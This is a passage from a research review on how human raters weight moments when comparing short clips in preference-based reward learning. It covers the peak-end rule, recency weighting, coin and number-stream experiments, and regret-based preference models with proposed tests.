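An experiment that changes the ending while keeping the average fixed is more informative than any of these correlations. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, came close to this with a heated probe on the forearm. Twenty people each rated the overall pain of 64 bursts of heat lasting 10 or 14 seconds. Some bursts were mirror images. For example, one burst stayed at 45°C for the first half and then climbed to 48°C, while another started at 48°C, cooled to 45°C and stayed there. Both had the same peak and average temperature.

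People found the burst with the hot ending much worse. Ariely put everyone's ratings on a common scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, on which the hot ending scored 54 and the mild ending 39. In all four such pairs he tested, the hotter ending got the worse rating, by about 10 points on average, whereas an unweighted average of temperatures predicts no difference.

The result doesn't support the whole peak–end rule, because the peaks were identical, and recency weighting would predict it equally well. It also doesn't show whether the final temperature or the trend mattered, because every burst with a hot ending was also getting hotter, and Ariely had no data that could separate the two. Some participants told him that they feared severe pain as the heat rose and felt relief as it fell. Felt pain may also have followed a different course from skin temperature, though in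 a second experiment, with pressure on a finger, people's running reports of pain closely tracked the pressure. Still, Ariely's experiment is more relevant to raters than a study of whole days, because its episodes, like reward-learning clips, were short, continuous and judged immediately.

Other experiments that support the peak-end rule did not hold the average constant. Müller, Witteman and colleagues (2019), in *All’s Bad That Ends Bad*, showed 64 women part of a horror film. For half of them it stopped at the most frightening moment, after about ten and a half minutes. The rest saw three more minutes that were only moderately frightening. At least 20 minutes later, the first group rated how frightening the film had been at 85.5 out of 100, and the second group at 74.7. The milder ending evidently made the film seem less frightening in retrospect, but Müller and colleagues did not record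 fear from moment to moment, so we can't tell whether the extra minutes raised or lowered the average.

Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, replicated findings that look like an end effect, but argue that endings get no extra weight merely for coming last. They present evidence that other processes produce the pattern. If they are right, B-Pref's recency weighting will fit only clips whose endings matter for some other reason, such as showing how an attempt turned out.

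Kahneman replies in Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, in which he and two critics set out where they agree and disagree. He holds that people form an impression of a representative moment and store the episode's length separately. All three accept that people normally form such an impression and that it leaves out duration.

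This makes Kahneman's position harder to refute with evidence for averaging, but it also brings the two sides closer. A representative moment could be a blend of the peak and the end, or something near the average. The two sides still disagree about how unequal the moments' weights are. The judgements of Schäfer and colleagues' listeners fell somewhere between plain averaging and the strict peak–end rule.

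### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Intensity is the condition that researchers mention most. Li and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, suggest that the peak–end rule predicts judgements better, relative to the average, as episodes become more intense, and that evidence for the rule is weaker in everyday events. This is plausible, but most of the intense episodes studied were also painful, so it is hard to separate the effect of intensity from that of unpleasantness. It is also unclear how intensity applies to raters, who probably feel very little while watching a simulated robot, though a fall may stand out sharply from the rest of the clip.

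The two experiments in *On the making of an experience* indicate that people combine moments differently depending on whether they see an experience as continuous or as a series of parts. Miron-Shatz left open whether her results would hold for events that, unlike days, form a unit with a single purpose. Li and colleagues suggest that the peak–end rule's advantage grows when an episode divides easily into segments, whereas the other two papers might lead one to expect it to do best in single, continuous episodes. This disagreement matters more for longer clips that include several attempts at a task, because a clip of one or two seconds is usually a single continuous movement.

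Delay appears to weaken the peak-end effect, at least over weeks. Strijbosch and colleagues cite a study of holidays in which peaks and ends predicted people's overall judgements the day after they got home and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. According to Li and colleagues, people judging after a long interval rely more on general knowledge about the event and less on its details. Another holiday study in their review found that the average over each 24 hours predicted remembered happiness best both immediately and a month later, so delay can't explain every failure of the peak-end rule. Raters in reward learning answer within seconds, so there is no reason to expect fading memory to weaken the effect in them.

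Asking people to rate an experience while it is happening may change how they judge it later. Ariely worried that people would base their overall rating partly on the pattern of ratings they had just given. In his finger-pressure experiment, forty people went through the same set of stimuli, lasting 10, 20 or 40 seconds, once with continuous ratings and once without. He concluded that the continuous ratings affected the overall ratings. The cold-water experiment suggests a smaller problem, since its results were similar with and without the dial. Any such effect matters because almost every study that compares the peak, the end and the average depends on continuous ratings, which reward-learning raters don't give.

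The last condition is whether anything draws attention to duration. In the joint comment, Ariely and colleagues agree that people take duration into account when it is obvious, as in a choice between a five-day cruise and a two-week one, and that showing the same person episodes of many different lengths makes duration more noticeable. The wording of the question also matters, because someone who asks how painful a colonoscopy was normally wants to know about the pain, not how long the procedure took.

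Kahneman disagrees with Ariely and Loewenstein about whether people still neglect duration when they have to choose. He reports that 89 patients said, a month after a colonoscopy, whether they would prefer another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future. The correlation he reports between their answers and the length of the procedure was 0.01. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the choice was hypothetical and that most of the patients had received drugs, some of which distort the sense of time. They also point out that peak and end pain explained less than 4% of the variation in the answers. In their own experiments, people who named a price for enduring pain again did take its duration into account.

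People in Varey and Kahneman's experiment read lists of discomfort ratings, and this format may account for some of their duration neglect. Schuttevaar, in a student thesis, cites work by Liersch and McKenzie suggesting that duration neglect disappears when people see graphs instead of lists of numbers. A video also shows time passing, unlike a list of numbers. When two clips are equally long, however, raters have no difference in duration to neglect, so their choices depend entirely on how they weight the moments inside each clip.

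## Whether the effects appear when people compare short sequences and video clips

Most of the evidence so far concerns pain, pleasure or fear that people felt themselves, often for minutes or hours. A rater in reward learning watches a few seconds of a machine's behaviour, often twice and side by side with the other clip. Some of these differences should make the peak and the end matter less, but others could make them matter more.

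### How watching a clip differs from living through an episode

| What is different for the rater | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The clip lasts seconds, not minutes | Weaker recency, because the start has had little time to fade |
| The rater feels little | Weaker peak effect, unless something on the screen stands out |
| The rater answers immediately | Stronger effects than in studies that ask weeks later |
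| The rater can watch again | Weaker recency, because the start gets a second viewing |
| The two clips play side by side | Unclear: moments are easier to compare but attention is divided |
| The rater is judging success at a task | Stronger end effect if the ending shows whether the attempt worked |
| The clip often stops mid-movement | Weaker end effect, because the last moment concludes nothing |

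Replaying a clip also makes it less clear what counts as the end. If the video loops until the rater answers, the last thing they see may come from the middle of the clip.

The difference between watching and feeling may matter less than it seems, since the doctors and nurses in the colonoscopy study judged patients' discomfort much as the patients did. But they were watching a person in pain, and for much longer than two seconds. The arguments in the table conflict, so they don't establish how large the effects are for raters. Experiments with short sequences provide better evidence, especially those in which the experimenter knows the true total.

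### Rapid streams of numbers

In *Salience driven value integration explains decision biases and preference reversal*, Tsetsos, Chater and Usher (2012) showed people two streams of numbers at once, one on each side of a screen. Each stream had up to 24 numbers, shown at two or four per second, so the longest streams lasted 12 or 6 seconds. Participants imagined that the numbers were past slot machine payouts or stock market values, and chose the stream with the higher value overall. The two streams were equally long, so the one with the higher average also had the higher total and was the correct choice.

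Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) report in *The influence of attention on value integration* that people picked the correct stream of rapidly presented numbers about 80% of the time, but their errors were systematic. Participants gave later numbers more weight, and Tsetsos and colleagues found that this recency effect grew with the length of the sequence. Participants also gave extra weight to extreme numbers, either high or low depending on the question. They tended to pick the more variable stream both when asked which was better and when asked which to reject.

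Tsetsos and colleagues explain this paradox by supposing that people compare the two numbers on the screen at each moment, giving more weight to the higher one when looking for the better stream and to the lower one when looking for the worse. For example, a variable stream of 80, 20, 80, 20 and a steady stream of 50, 50, 50, 50 both add up to 200. If someone looking for the better stream gives full weight to the higher number in each pair and half weight to the lower, the variable stream scores 80 + 10 + 80 + 10 = 180 and the steady one 25 + 50 + 25 + 50 = 150. If someone looking for the worse stream gives full weight to the lower number and half weight to the higher, the scores are 120 and 150, so the variable stream now looks worse.

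This creates a problem for reward learning that the peak–end rule doesn't. The Bradley–Terry model gives each clip one score, whichever clip it is compared with. In the example, the steady stream scores 150 against the variable stream, but it would score only 100 against a stream of 60s, because it would lose every comparison. If raters judge side-by-side clips like this, no score for single clips will predict their choices exactly, even one that includes the peak and the end. The effect may be smaller for videos of a robot, because two videos are harder to match up moment by moment than two columns of numbers.

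Kunar and colleagues tested whether people also give a moment more weight just because it catches their eye. Their streams had 12 numbers each and lasted 3.6 seconds. Both streams contained the same numbers, with one in reverse order, so neither was better, but participants didn't know this. In some trials, the highest or lowest number in one stream was red, and participants knew that the colour was unrelated to which stream was better. They still chose the stream with the red number 61% of the time when that number was the highest and 44% when it was the lowest. The experiment had only 19 usable participants, but a second one with green numbers gave similar results.

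In later experiments, Kunar and colleagues asked people to watch for a particular number while also judging the stream. People were worse at spotting it shortly after an unusually high or low number. An extreme moment may therefore gain influence partly because people miss what comes next. If the same happens with videos, a rater who sees a robot stumble may not give it full credit for recovering.

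However, *Over- and Underweighting of Extreme Values* (2024) notes that much earlier research found that extreme values have less influence than they should. Its own study tested whether the effect depends on the task by having 586 people either average one stream of values or compare two interleaved streams. People seem to give extremes extra weight when they are comparing. Raters in reward learning also compare clips, which is some reason to expect their choices to depend heavily on extreme moments.

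### Coins that people could keep

The task in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* (Vestergaard and Schultz, 2015) was even closer to a rater's. Participants watched one sequence of gold coins, then another, and chose which to keep. The coins varied in size and appeared about three per second, with up to 19 in a sequence, so the longest sequences lasted nearly seven seconds. Vestergaard and Schultz had earlier measured how much each participant valued each size of coin by having them bid for single coins in an auction. The correct choice was the sequence with the larger total, and choosing it earned more money.

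Eight men did a first version of the task. When two sequences contained the same coins in opposite orders, they chose the one with growing coins 78% of the time. A rater who added up the coins would have no preference, and the biggest coin was the same in both, so the preference must come from the order. When a longer sequence of shrinking coins competed with a shorter one of growing coins, they chose the longer and more valuable sequence only 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. They did take length into account when the coins neither grew nor shrank, choosing the longer sequence 79% of the time.

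A further 32 men saw a balanced mixture in which the longer sequence was as likely to grow as to shrink. They made the wrong choice 21% of the time overall, close to the error rate with streams of numbers. They chose the less valuable sequence 29% of the time when its coins grew and the other sequence's shrank, but 13% when it was the other way round. The order of the coins wouldn't affect errors if they were only random noise, as the summed-reward assumption allows.

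Vestergaard and Schultz modelled these choices with a *leaky integrator*, a running total that gradually loses what was added earlier. A coin seen t seconds before the end is weighted in proportion to e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ measures how slowly the total leaks. The B-Pref benchmark uses the same recency weighting, but in steps rather than seconds. Eight of the 32 men showed no leak. For the others, τ averaged 12.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 8.5, and those with faster leaks made more bad choices.

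In an earlier experiment, twenty men watched sequences of seven to ten coins, and Vestergaard and Schultz used a regression to predict their choices. The average value of the coins had a coefficient of 2.79, compared with 0.30 for the last coin and −0.43 for the first. If the average is held fixed, a bigger first coin means smaller coins later, so the negative coefficient shows that the first coin counted for less than a typical one, not that people disliked a big first coin. The average was clearly the main influence, although the coefficients aren't strictly comparable because single coins vary more than averages do.

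These participants were all young men, and they had a financial reason to get the total right. After the experiment, most said they had roughly sorted the coins by size and looked for the sequence with the most large ones. This crude way of adding up takes more of the sequence into account than the peak–end rule does, but it ignores small differences between coins.

### When people simply receive the rewards

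In *The retrospective evaluation of payment sequences* (Langer, Sarin and Weber, 2000), people who merely received a series of payments mostly chose the sequence with the highest total, and neither the peak nor the end had any systematic effect. When the payments depended on their effort and performance in strenuous tasks, people often failed to choose the highest total. They strongly neglected duration, and the end had a weaker but significant influence. The number of peak losses in a sequence also strongly influenced how attractive people found it.

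Someone watching a robot is more like the people who merely received payments, which suggests that raters may add up the value of what they see fairly well. But a payment is already a number in a familiar unit, while a rater has to decide what each movement is worth. The effect of the number of peak losses is also hard to explain with the usual peak–end rule, which considers only the most intense moment and the ending. Like the men who looked for large coins, these participants may have been counting the moments that stood out. A rater who does this would mark a robot down more for stumbling twice than once, even if the worst stumble and the ending were the same. A strict peak–end rater would give both clips the same score.

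In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, 66 men rated the attractiveness of women in photographs and later rated their satisfaction with sequences of the photographs. Each sequence had four or seven pictures, shown for 1.3 seconds each. The average of the individual ratings best predicted the overall ratings, though the peak and the end were also significant predictors. The overall ratings had no right answer because the participants were reporting their own satisfaction. The participants also had to remember the pictures for a memory test, which may have encouraged them to attend to every picture.

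Duration neglect can also depend on how an episode is displayed. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that Varey and Kahneman's lists of discomfort ratings had made averaging easy, and that a graph would make the total area easier to judge. They had 113 students evaluate 36 episodes, shown to some as lists and to others as bar charts, and found that the charts eliminated duration neglect.

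This weakens the case for applying the peak–end rule to onlookers, since Varey and Kahneman's lists provided some of the best evidence for it. Liersch and McKenzie conclude that when people don't have to remember an episode, they use all its moments, not just the peak and end. A video falls between the two conditions because viewers don't need to recall it from long ago but can't see all of it at once, as they can with a chart.

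### Television pictures that change in quality

In the 1990s, engineers studied how people judge short videos because compression in digital television caused visible distortion that came and went, especially in scenes with a lot of movement. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) point out in *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* that the standard test, which showed viewers ten seconds of video, couldn't easily deal with quality that varied over time. In tests with 30-second sequences, viewers typically rated a sequence about half a point lower on a five-point scale if a given distortion came in the last ten seconds rather than the first ten.

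Hands and Avons (2001) ran five experiments in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*. Viewers rated a 30-second sequence lower when the worst pictures came at the end than when they came at the beginning. The length of the bad patch made little difference to the rating. The picture quality at its worst point predicted the overall rating best.

These viewers are more like raters than colonoscopy patients are. They watched short videos, felt no pain, and judged what was on the screen rather than their own lives. But they were giving opinions on quality, so the total wasn't the correct answer, since a brief but terrible distortion might reasonably spoil a programme more than a long, faint one.

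Hands and Avons also found that the recency effect disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously while watching. If continuous rating makes people weight the moments more evenly, studies that rely on it may underestimate how much the end matters to people who give only one rating afterwards.

In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder tried to predict overall ratings from momentary ones. Viewers rated a three-minute video continuously and gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. The model mainly combined a nonlinear average of the momentary ratings with weights that decay exponentially going back from the end, as in a leaky integrator. Neuroscientists studying coins arrived at the same form of recency weighting as these television engineers.

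### What the measured weights imply for a two-second clip

The leak that Vestergaard and Schultz measured gives an estimate of how much recency to expect in a rater. With τ = 12.2 seconds, the first moment of a two-second clip still has e^(−2/12.2), or 85%, of the weight of the last moment. The final quarter of the clip gets about 27% of the total weight, compared with 25% from a rater who adds up all moments equally. The final quarter would get only about 30% even from a rater one standard deviation below the average, with τ = 3.7 seconds.

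B-Pref's simulated myopic rater discounts earlier steps far more quickly than people did in the coin experiment. If the two-second clip has fifty steps, γ = 0.9 per step corresponds to a time constant of about 0.38 seconds, roughly a thirtieth of the average in that experiment. To match that average, γ would have to be about 0.997. The simulated rater is still useful for testing whether an algorithm handles strong recency effects, but it is probably a poor estimate of how people judge clips this short.

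The same leak of 12.2 seconds has a larger effect in longer clips. The first moment of a ten-second clip has 44% of the weight of the last, and the last ten seconds of a 30-second video have about five times the weight of the first ten. The clear recency effect in the television studies is therefore consistent with a very small one in clips of one or two seconds.

This calculation assumes that forgetting depends on time. If it depends instead on how much has happened, a busy two-second clip could show more recency than the estimate suggests. The start of a very short clip may even count for more than the end. When people judge which of two flickering disks is brighter overall, they give more weight to early moments in displays of one or two seconds, and to both early and late moments in displays of three seconds. *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural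 activity* (Yoo, Bahg and colleagues, 2025) also reports extra weight on both early and late items, in judgements of value as well as perception.

Shortening a clip doesn't weaken the effect of its peak in the same way. In the experiment with red numbers, a single conspicuous item swayed choices between streams that lasted under four seconds, even though participants didn't have to remember anything for long. In the shortest clips, a conspicuous success or failure is therefore more likely than recency to distort raters' choices.

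### Measuring the weights on clips of agents

None of these experiments used clips of an agent. *PREFAB* comes close, since its participants annotated recordings of themselves playing video games, but it assumes the peak–end rule rather than testing it. The system predicts where a player's feelings changed abruptly, asks the player to annotate only those stretches, and fills in the rest by interpolation. In a study with 25 people, this reduced the workload without lowering the quality of the annotations. A few stretches can therefore be enough to reconstruct how someone's feelings changed over time, but the study didn't test how people weight those stretches when choosing between two clips.

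A direct test needs people's choices between clips, together with the reward at every step. Knox and colleagues' gridworld dataset, for instance, combines human choices with known rewards. For each pair of equally long clips, let ΔS be the difference between their sums, ΔP the difference between their peaks and ΔE the difference between their final rewards. A logistic regression can then estimate

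log-odds of choosing clip 1 = b₀ + b_S ΔS + b_P ΔP + b_E ΔE

where b₀ picks up any general preference for the clip on the left or the clip shown first. If raters add up, b_P and b_E will be zero. If they follow the peak–end rule in its simplest form, b_S will be zero and the other two coefficients will be equal. Any mixture of the two will show up as well, which matters because the experiments with coins and pictures suggest that the truth may be a mixture.

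The regression can work only if the pairs separate the three quantities, which randomly chosen clips seldom do. In clips of three or four steps, the last step will often be the peak. It would be better to construct pairs like these:

| What the pair tests | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Equal in both clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on the end | 1, 6, 0, 0, 3 | 3, 6, 0, 0, 1 | Sum and peak |
| Extra weight on the peak | 0, 8, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Sum and end |
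| Any weight on other moments | 3, 6, 3, 3, 2 | 0, 6, 0, 0, 2 | Peak and end |

An adding rater has no preference in the first two pairs and prefers clip 1 in the third. A peak–end rater prefers clip 1 in the first two and has no preference in the third. A recency-weighting rater with γ = 0.9 prefers clip 1 in the first pair but narrowly prefers clip 2 in the second, because the reward of 8 comes early. If raters choose clip 1 in the first pair 60% of the time instead of 50%, about 200 independent answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 800 answers. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so these totals should come from many raters.

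The experimenter also has to know how much the rater values each step, which may differ from its official reward. In the coin auction, perceived value was proportional to coin size raised to a power of about 0.48 on average, so people valued a coin four times as large only about twice as much. A rater who added up such values perfectly would seem to underweight peaks if the analysis used the official rewards. Vestergaard and Schultz avoided this by first measuring how much people valued single coins, and an experimenter could do the same for a gridworld by having raters compare single steps.

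Good and bad peaks need separate coefficients, since a robot's worst moment may count for more than its best. The clips in each pair should also end in equally promising positions, so that raters' expectations about what happens next aren't mistaken for extra weight on the end of the clip.

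## The view that raters judge where a clip leads

A clip shows only part of what an agent does, but a rater who understands the task can often guess what comes next. If a delivery van is one street from its destination when the clip stops, most people will expect it to arrive. Knox and colleagues argue that raters judge how good the agent's decisions were, not how much reward it collected during the clip. If so, the agent's positions at the start and end of a clip will affect raters' choices.

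Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car starts out on course for the wall but escapes with a scrape, so it loses some reward. A rater who adds up rewards would prefer the car that is about to crash. They suspect that most readers would prefer the car that got away.

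### Regret

The *value* of a state, V*(s), is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that state onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

V*(start) is the most reward the agent could have collected from where it began. The bracket is the sum of what it did collect during the clip and the most it can still collect afterwards. The difference, regret, is the reward the agent lost through its decisions during the clip. It is zero if every move was the best available and positive otherwise. To predict choices, Knox and colleagues put regret into the logistic formula with a minus sign, so clips with less regret score higher.

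Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for every move except the one that reaches its destination, for which it gets 50. From k moves away, the highest total reward it can get is 51 − k. In the two clips below, the van starts four moves away and makes three moves.

| | Van approaches | Van retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 47 | 47 |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| Moves from the destination at the end | 1 | 7 |
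| Value of the last state | 50 | 44 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

A rater who adds up rewards would be equally likely to choose either clip, but one who goes by regret would choose the clip of the approaching van 99.8% of the time.

The value of the first state matters when clips start in different places. Suppose one van starts ten moves from its destination and drives straight towards it for three moves, while another starts three moves away, wanders, and ends up four moves away. Adding the last state's value to the partial return gives the first van 41 and the second 44, and the second scores higher only because it started closer. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the first van. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, uses the score that leaves out the first state's value and credits that score to Marklund and Van Roy. Knox and colleagues also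 tried it, and the policies they learned with it were never better than those they learned with regret.

A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its moves, because the values of the states in between cancel out when those regrets are added. A rater who judges by regret therefore gives every move equal weight, as the summed-reward assumption requires, but adds up the quality of the decisions instead of the rewards.

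### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested their account on people with a similar task, in which a van moves one cell at a time around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the delivery. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some cells contain a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1.

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps, then drove it twice on the map used in the study. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting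 one. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well and had practised it, which may not be true of someone hired to judge a robot.

The map allows nearly 30 million pairs of three-move clips. Knox and colleagues sampled pairs whose two clips differed by varying amounts in partial return and in the change in state value from start to end. They deliberately included many pairs for which regret and partial return predict opposite choices. This first batch supplied 1,437 of the answers. A later batch, added only to help the summed-reward model, included clips in which the delivery ended early. Choosing pairs on which the models disagree helps tell the models apart, but it probably makes the gap between them look larger than randomly chosen pairs would.

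The most direct test holds the difference in partial return constant. Knox and colleagues looked separately at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 and pairs where they differed by exactly 2. In both groups, the change in state value had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with people's choices, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. So people were responding to something that the partial return leaves out.

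That test combines the first and last states. To separate them, Knox and colleagues also fitted a model with a separate weight for each of the three parts of regret. The table shows the weights, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

| | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward assumption | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

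These raters gave almost as much weight to a dollar the van could still earn after the clip as to a dollar it earned during the clip. They were therefore only slightly short-sighted about what the clip's last state could lead to.

The first state had only about half the influence that regret would give it. Perhaps people paid less attention to where the van started. Recency weighting could also produce this pattern, if raters judged each move by how much it helped and gave earlier moves less weight. If the weights shrank by a quarter with each move back from the end, the ratio between the first and last states would be roughly what Knox and colleagues found. Their fitted model leaves out the states in the middle of the clip, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

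Next, they measured how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. The last column below converts the average loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual answers.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights on all three parts | 0.548 | 58% |

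Regret did better than partial return, but none of the models predicted individual answers well, partly because no model can do better than a coin toss on a "same" answer. Allowing for occasional random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to any model. The comparison didn't include a peak–end or recency-weighted model, so the study supports regret over the summed-reward assumption but not over those accounts.

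### The policies that each model produced

Knox and colleagues then used people's answers to fit a reward function under each model, found the best policy for that reward function, and measured how well the policy did on the true reward. On their scale, driving at random scores 0, perfect driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

With about 180 answers or more, the regret and partial return models both always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, and the difference was statistically significant for most set sizes but not for the smallest. On 100 new maps with the same true reward, the regret model did about as well as the partial return model for some set sizes and better for the rest.

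The contrast was much larger with only the first batch of pairs. The regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, which is far worse than driving at random. However, this gap is little evidence of how people judge clips. In the first batch, both clips in a pair contained the same number of moves, so adding a constant to the reward for every move would not have changed any predicted choice. If that constant makes the reward for a move positive instead of negative, the best policy is to drive around forever and never deliver anything. Removing only the pairs with clips that ended early was enough to cause the same failure. The models' success at predicting choices is therefore better evidence about raters than the policies are.

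### Which rewards the answers can reveal

This failure is an example of a more general problem. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips would be enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, using the fact that a clip has zero regret only if every move in it is optimal. If raters compare every clip with every other, the zero-regret clips will rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in each state.

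Partial return fails this test in three situations, including the case above, where runs can vary in length and a constant added to every reward goes undetected. It also fails when clips contain only one step, because the answers then can't show how much the rater discounts later steps.

The remaining failure occurs even when raters never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. A rater who adds up rewards will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these preferences can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A rater who judges by regret gives the winning and losing clips the same score, because the agent made the same decision in both, and prefers them to the safe clip only when the prize is more than 10. Knox and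 colleagues also ran simulations in which a gamble either won 1,000 or lost 50. Learning from regret-based preferences produced near-optimal policies on all ten maps, while learning from preferences based on partial return produced them on none.

The proof concerns hypothetical raters who follow regret exactly, so it isn't evidence that people already judge this way. It does give researchers a reason to want them to, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* examines whether training and interface design can encourage it.

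### What raters would have to know

Judging by regret is demanding because a rater has to know the best available behaviour from the first state and how much the agent could still achieve from the last state if it made no more mistakes. Knox and colleagues designed their task so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best route would often be hard to work out. Regret still predicted choices better than partial return did. Their raters presumably relied on rough impressions such as "getting closer". The equivalent is less clear for someone watching a simulated robot with many joints, who may have no idea what its best possible movement looks like.

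When outcomes depend partly on chance, a rater who judges by regret also has to give credit for a good decision that turned out badly, and none for a bad decision that turned out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and how the question is asked can influence which they judge.

Assmus and colleagues proposed their 2026 variant partly because raters may not know the best policy. They assume only that a rater can estimate how the agent on the screen will do if it carries on as it has been. The score for a clip of L steps is

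r_1 + γ r_2 + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂

where Q̂ is the rater's estimate of the discounted reward from the last step onwards under the agent's *current* policy. The estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and discounting makes the error matter less in longer clips. With γ = 0.99, the error keeps 96% of its size in a clip of five steps and 61% in a clip of fifty.

The variant gives a different result from regret when an agent reaches a good position but would act badly from there. For example, a van might drive straight to the last corner before its destination but habitually turn around there. A regret rater would find no fault with a clip that stops at the corner. A rater using Assmus and colleagues' variant would mark the clip down, but only after seeing enough of the van to know its habit. Assmus and colleagues' score also leaves out the first state, so it favours clips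 that begin in good positions.

This assumes less about what raters know, and it seems more plausible for unfamiliar tasks. But Assmus and colleagues tested their algorithm with simulated raters, whose estimates came from the rewards the agent later collected. Their results show that the algorithm can learn from such raters, but they don't show whether people judge this way.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to partly finished reasoning by language models. It argues that people imagine how an unfinished attempt will continue, so their choice between two attempts may depend on whether they expect one of them to go well or go wrong. On this view, two raters with the same goals can disagree about a clip because one is more optimistic.

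### Why looking ahead can resemble recency weighting

The value of the last state works like an extra reward at the end of the clip. An experimenter who records only the reward at each step could therefore mistake a rater who looks ahead for one who gives the end extra weight.

The two explanations are especially easy to confuse when the reward reflects progress. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to a goal. An agent that approaches the goal might collect −5, −4, −3, and one that moves away might collect −3, −4, −5, for the same total. A rater with recency weighting prefers the agent that approaches because its best step came last, and so does a peak–end rater. A rater who looks ahead also prefers it, because it finished closer to the goal. A regression on sums, peaks and final rewards would attribute the preference to the final reward whichever explanation was true.

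Looking ahead can't explain every end effect. In the experiment by Vestergaard and Schultz, nothing followed the last coin, but people still preferred sequences in which the coins grew. The forgetting they measured was slow, however, and would hardly matter in a clip of one or two seconds. The value of the last state can matter in a clip of any length. In the van example, three moves created a difference of 6 in that value, with no difference in the rewards collected. If raters of very short clips do care about endings, looking ahead seems a more likely reason than forgetting.

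### Two comparisons that separate the accounts

Two clips can separate the accounts if they have the same reward at every step and differ only in the value of the last state. The clips of the approaching and retreating vans meet this condition, since both vans start at the same point and collect −1, −1, −1. Raters who look ahead should choose the approaching van, while those who add up the rewards, follow the peak–end rule or weight recent steps more heavily should have no preference.

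A rater might also choose that van because each step towards the destination feels like a small success. To rule this out, an experimenter could hide the destination until the van has stopped. Raters would then have no reason to like one van's moves more than the other's while watching, but they would know by the end which van had finished in the better place.

This comparison also measures how short-sighted raters are about what follows the clip. A rater who ignores everything after the clip will have no preference, but ordinary impatience would only weaken the preference. If a rater looks beyond the end of the clip but gives each move half the weight of the one before (a discount factor of 0.5), the approaching van is still better by 6.4 points. With a discount factor of 0.2, the gap falls to 0.4, and the rater would choose the approaching van about 60% of the time. Some raters may instead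 look only a few moves ahead. They would see the advantage of finishing one move from the destination rather than seven, but might see none in finishing twelve moves away rather than eighteen. Varying the van's distance from the destination would show how far ahead people look.

The other comparison keeps the first state, the last state and the total the same, and moves a good step from early in the clip to late. Suppose two four-move routes lead around a block to the opposite corner. Each route has three moves over rough ground, with a penalty of 11 each, and one over smooth ground, with a penalty of 1.

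Smooth stretch early: −1, −11, −11, −11

Smooth stretch late: −11, −11, −1, −11

The rewards on both routes add up to −34. A rater who judges by regret has no preference between them, because all three parts of regret are equal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly notes that partial return and regret predict the same choices between complete runs when the runs begin and end in the same state and actions have predictable results. Any consistent preference between the two routes must therefore come from something other than partial return or regret, such as how raters weight the steps.

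With B-Pref's γ of 0.9, a recency-weighting rater would choose the late smooth stretch 85% of the time. With the average rate of forgetting from the coin experiment, and half a second per move, the figure would be 68%. A forward-discounting rater with γ = 0.9 would choose the *early* stretch 87% of the time. (These percentages assume that raters are as sensitive to a point of reward as the basic Bradley–Terry formula implies.)

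| How the rater judges | Same step rewards, different last states | Same states and total, good step moved later |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the rewards | No preference | No preference |
| Peak–end rule | No preference | No preference, as the peak and end are equal |
| Recency weighting | No preference | Prefers the good step late |
| Forward discounting, ignoring what follows | No preference | Prefers the good step early |
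| Regret, without discounting | Prefers the better last state | No preference |
| Current policy's prospects, with discounting | Prefers the state from which this agent will do better | Prefers the good step early |

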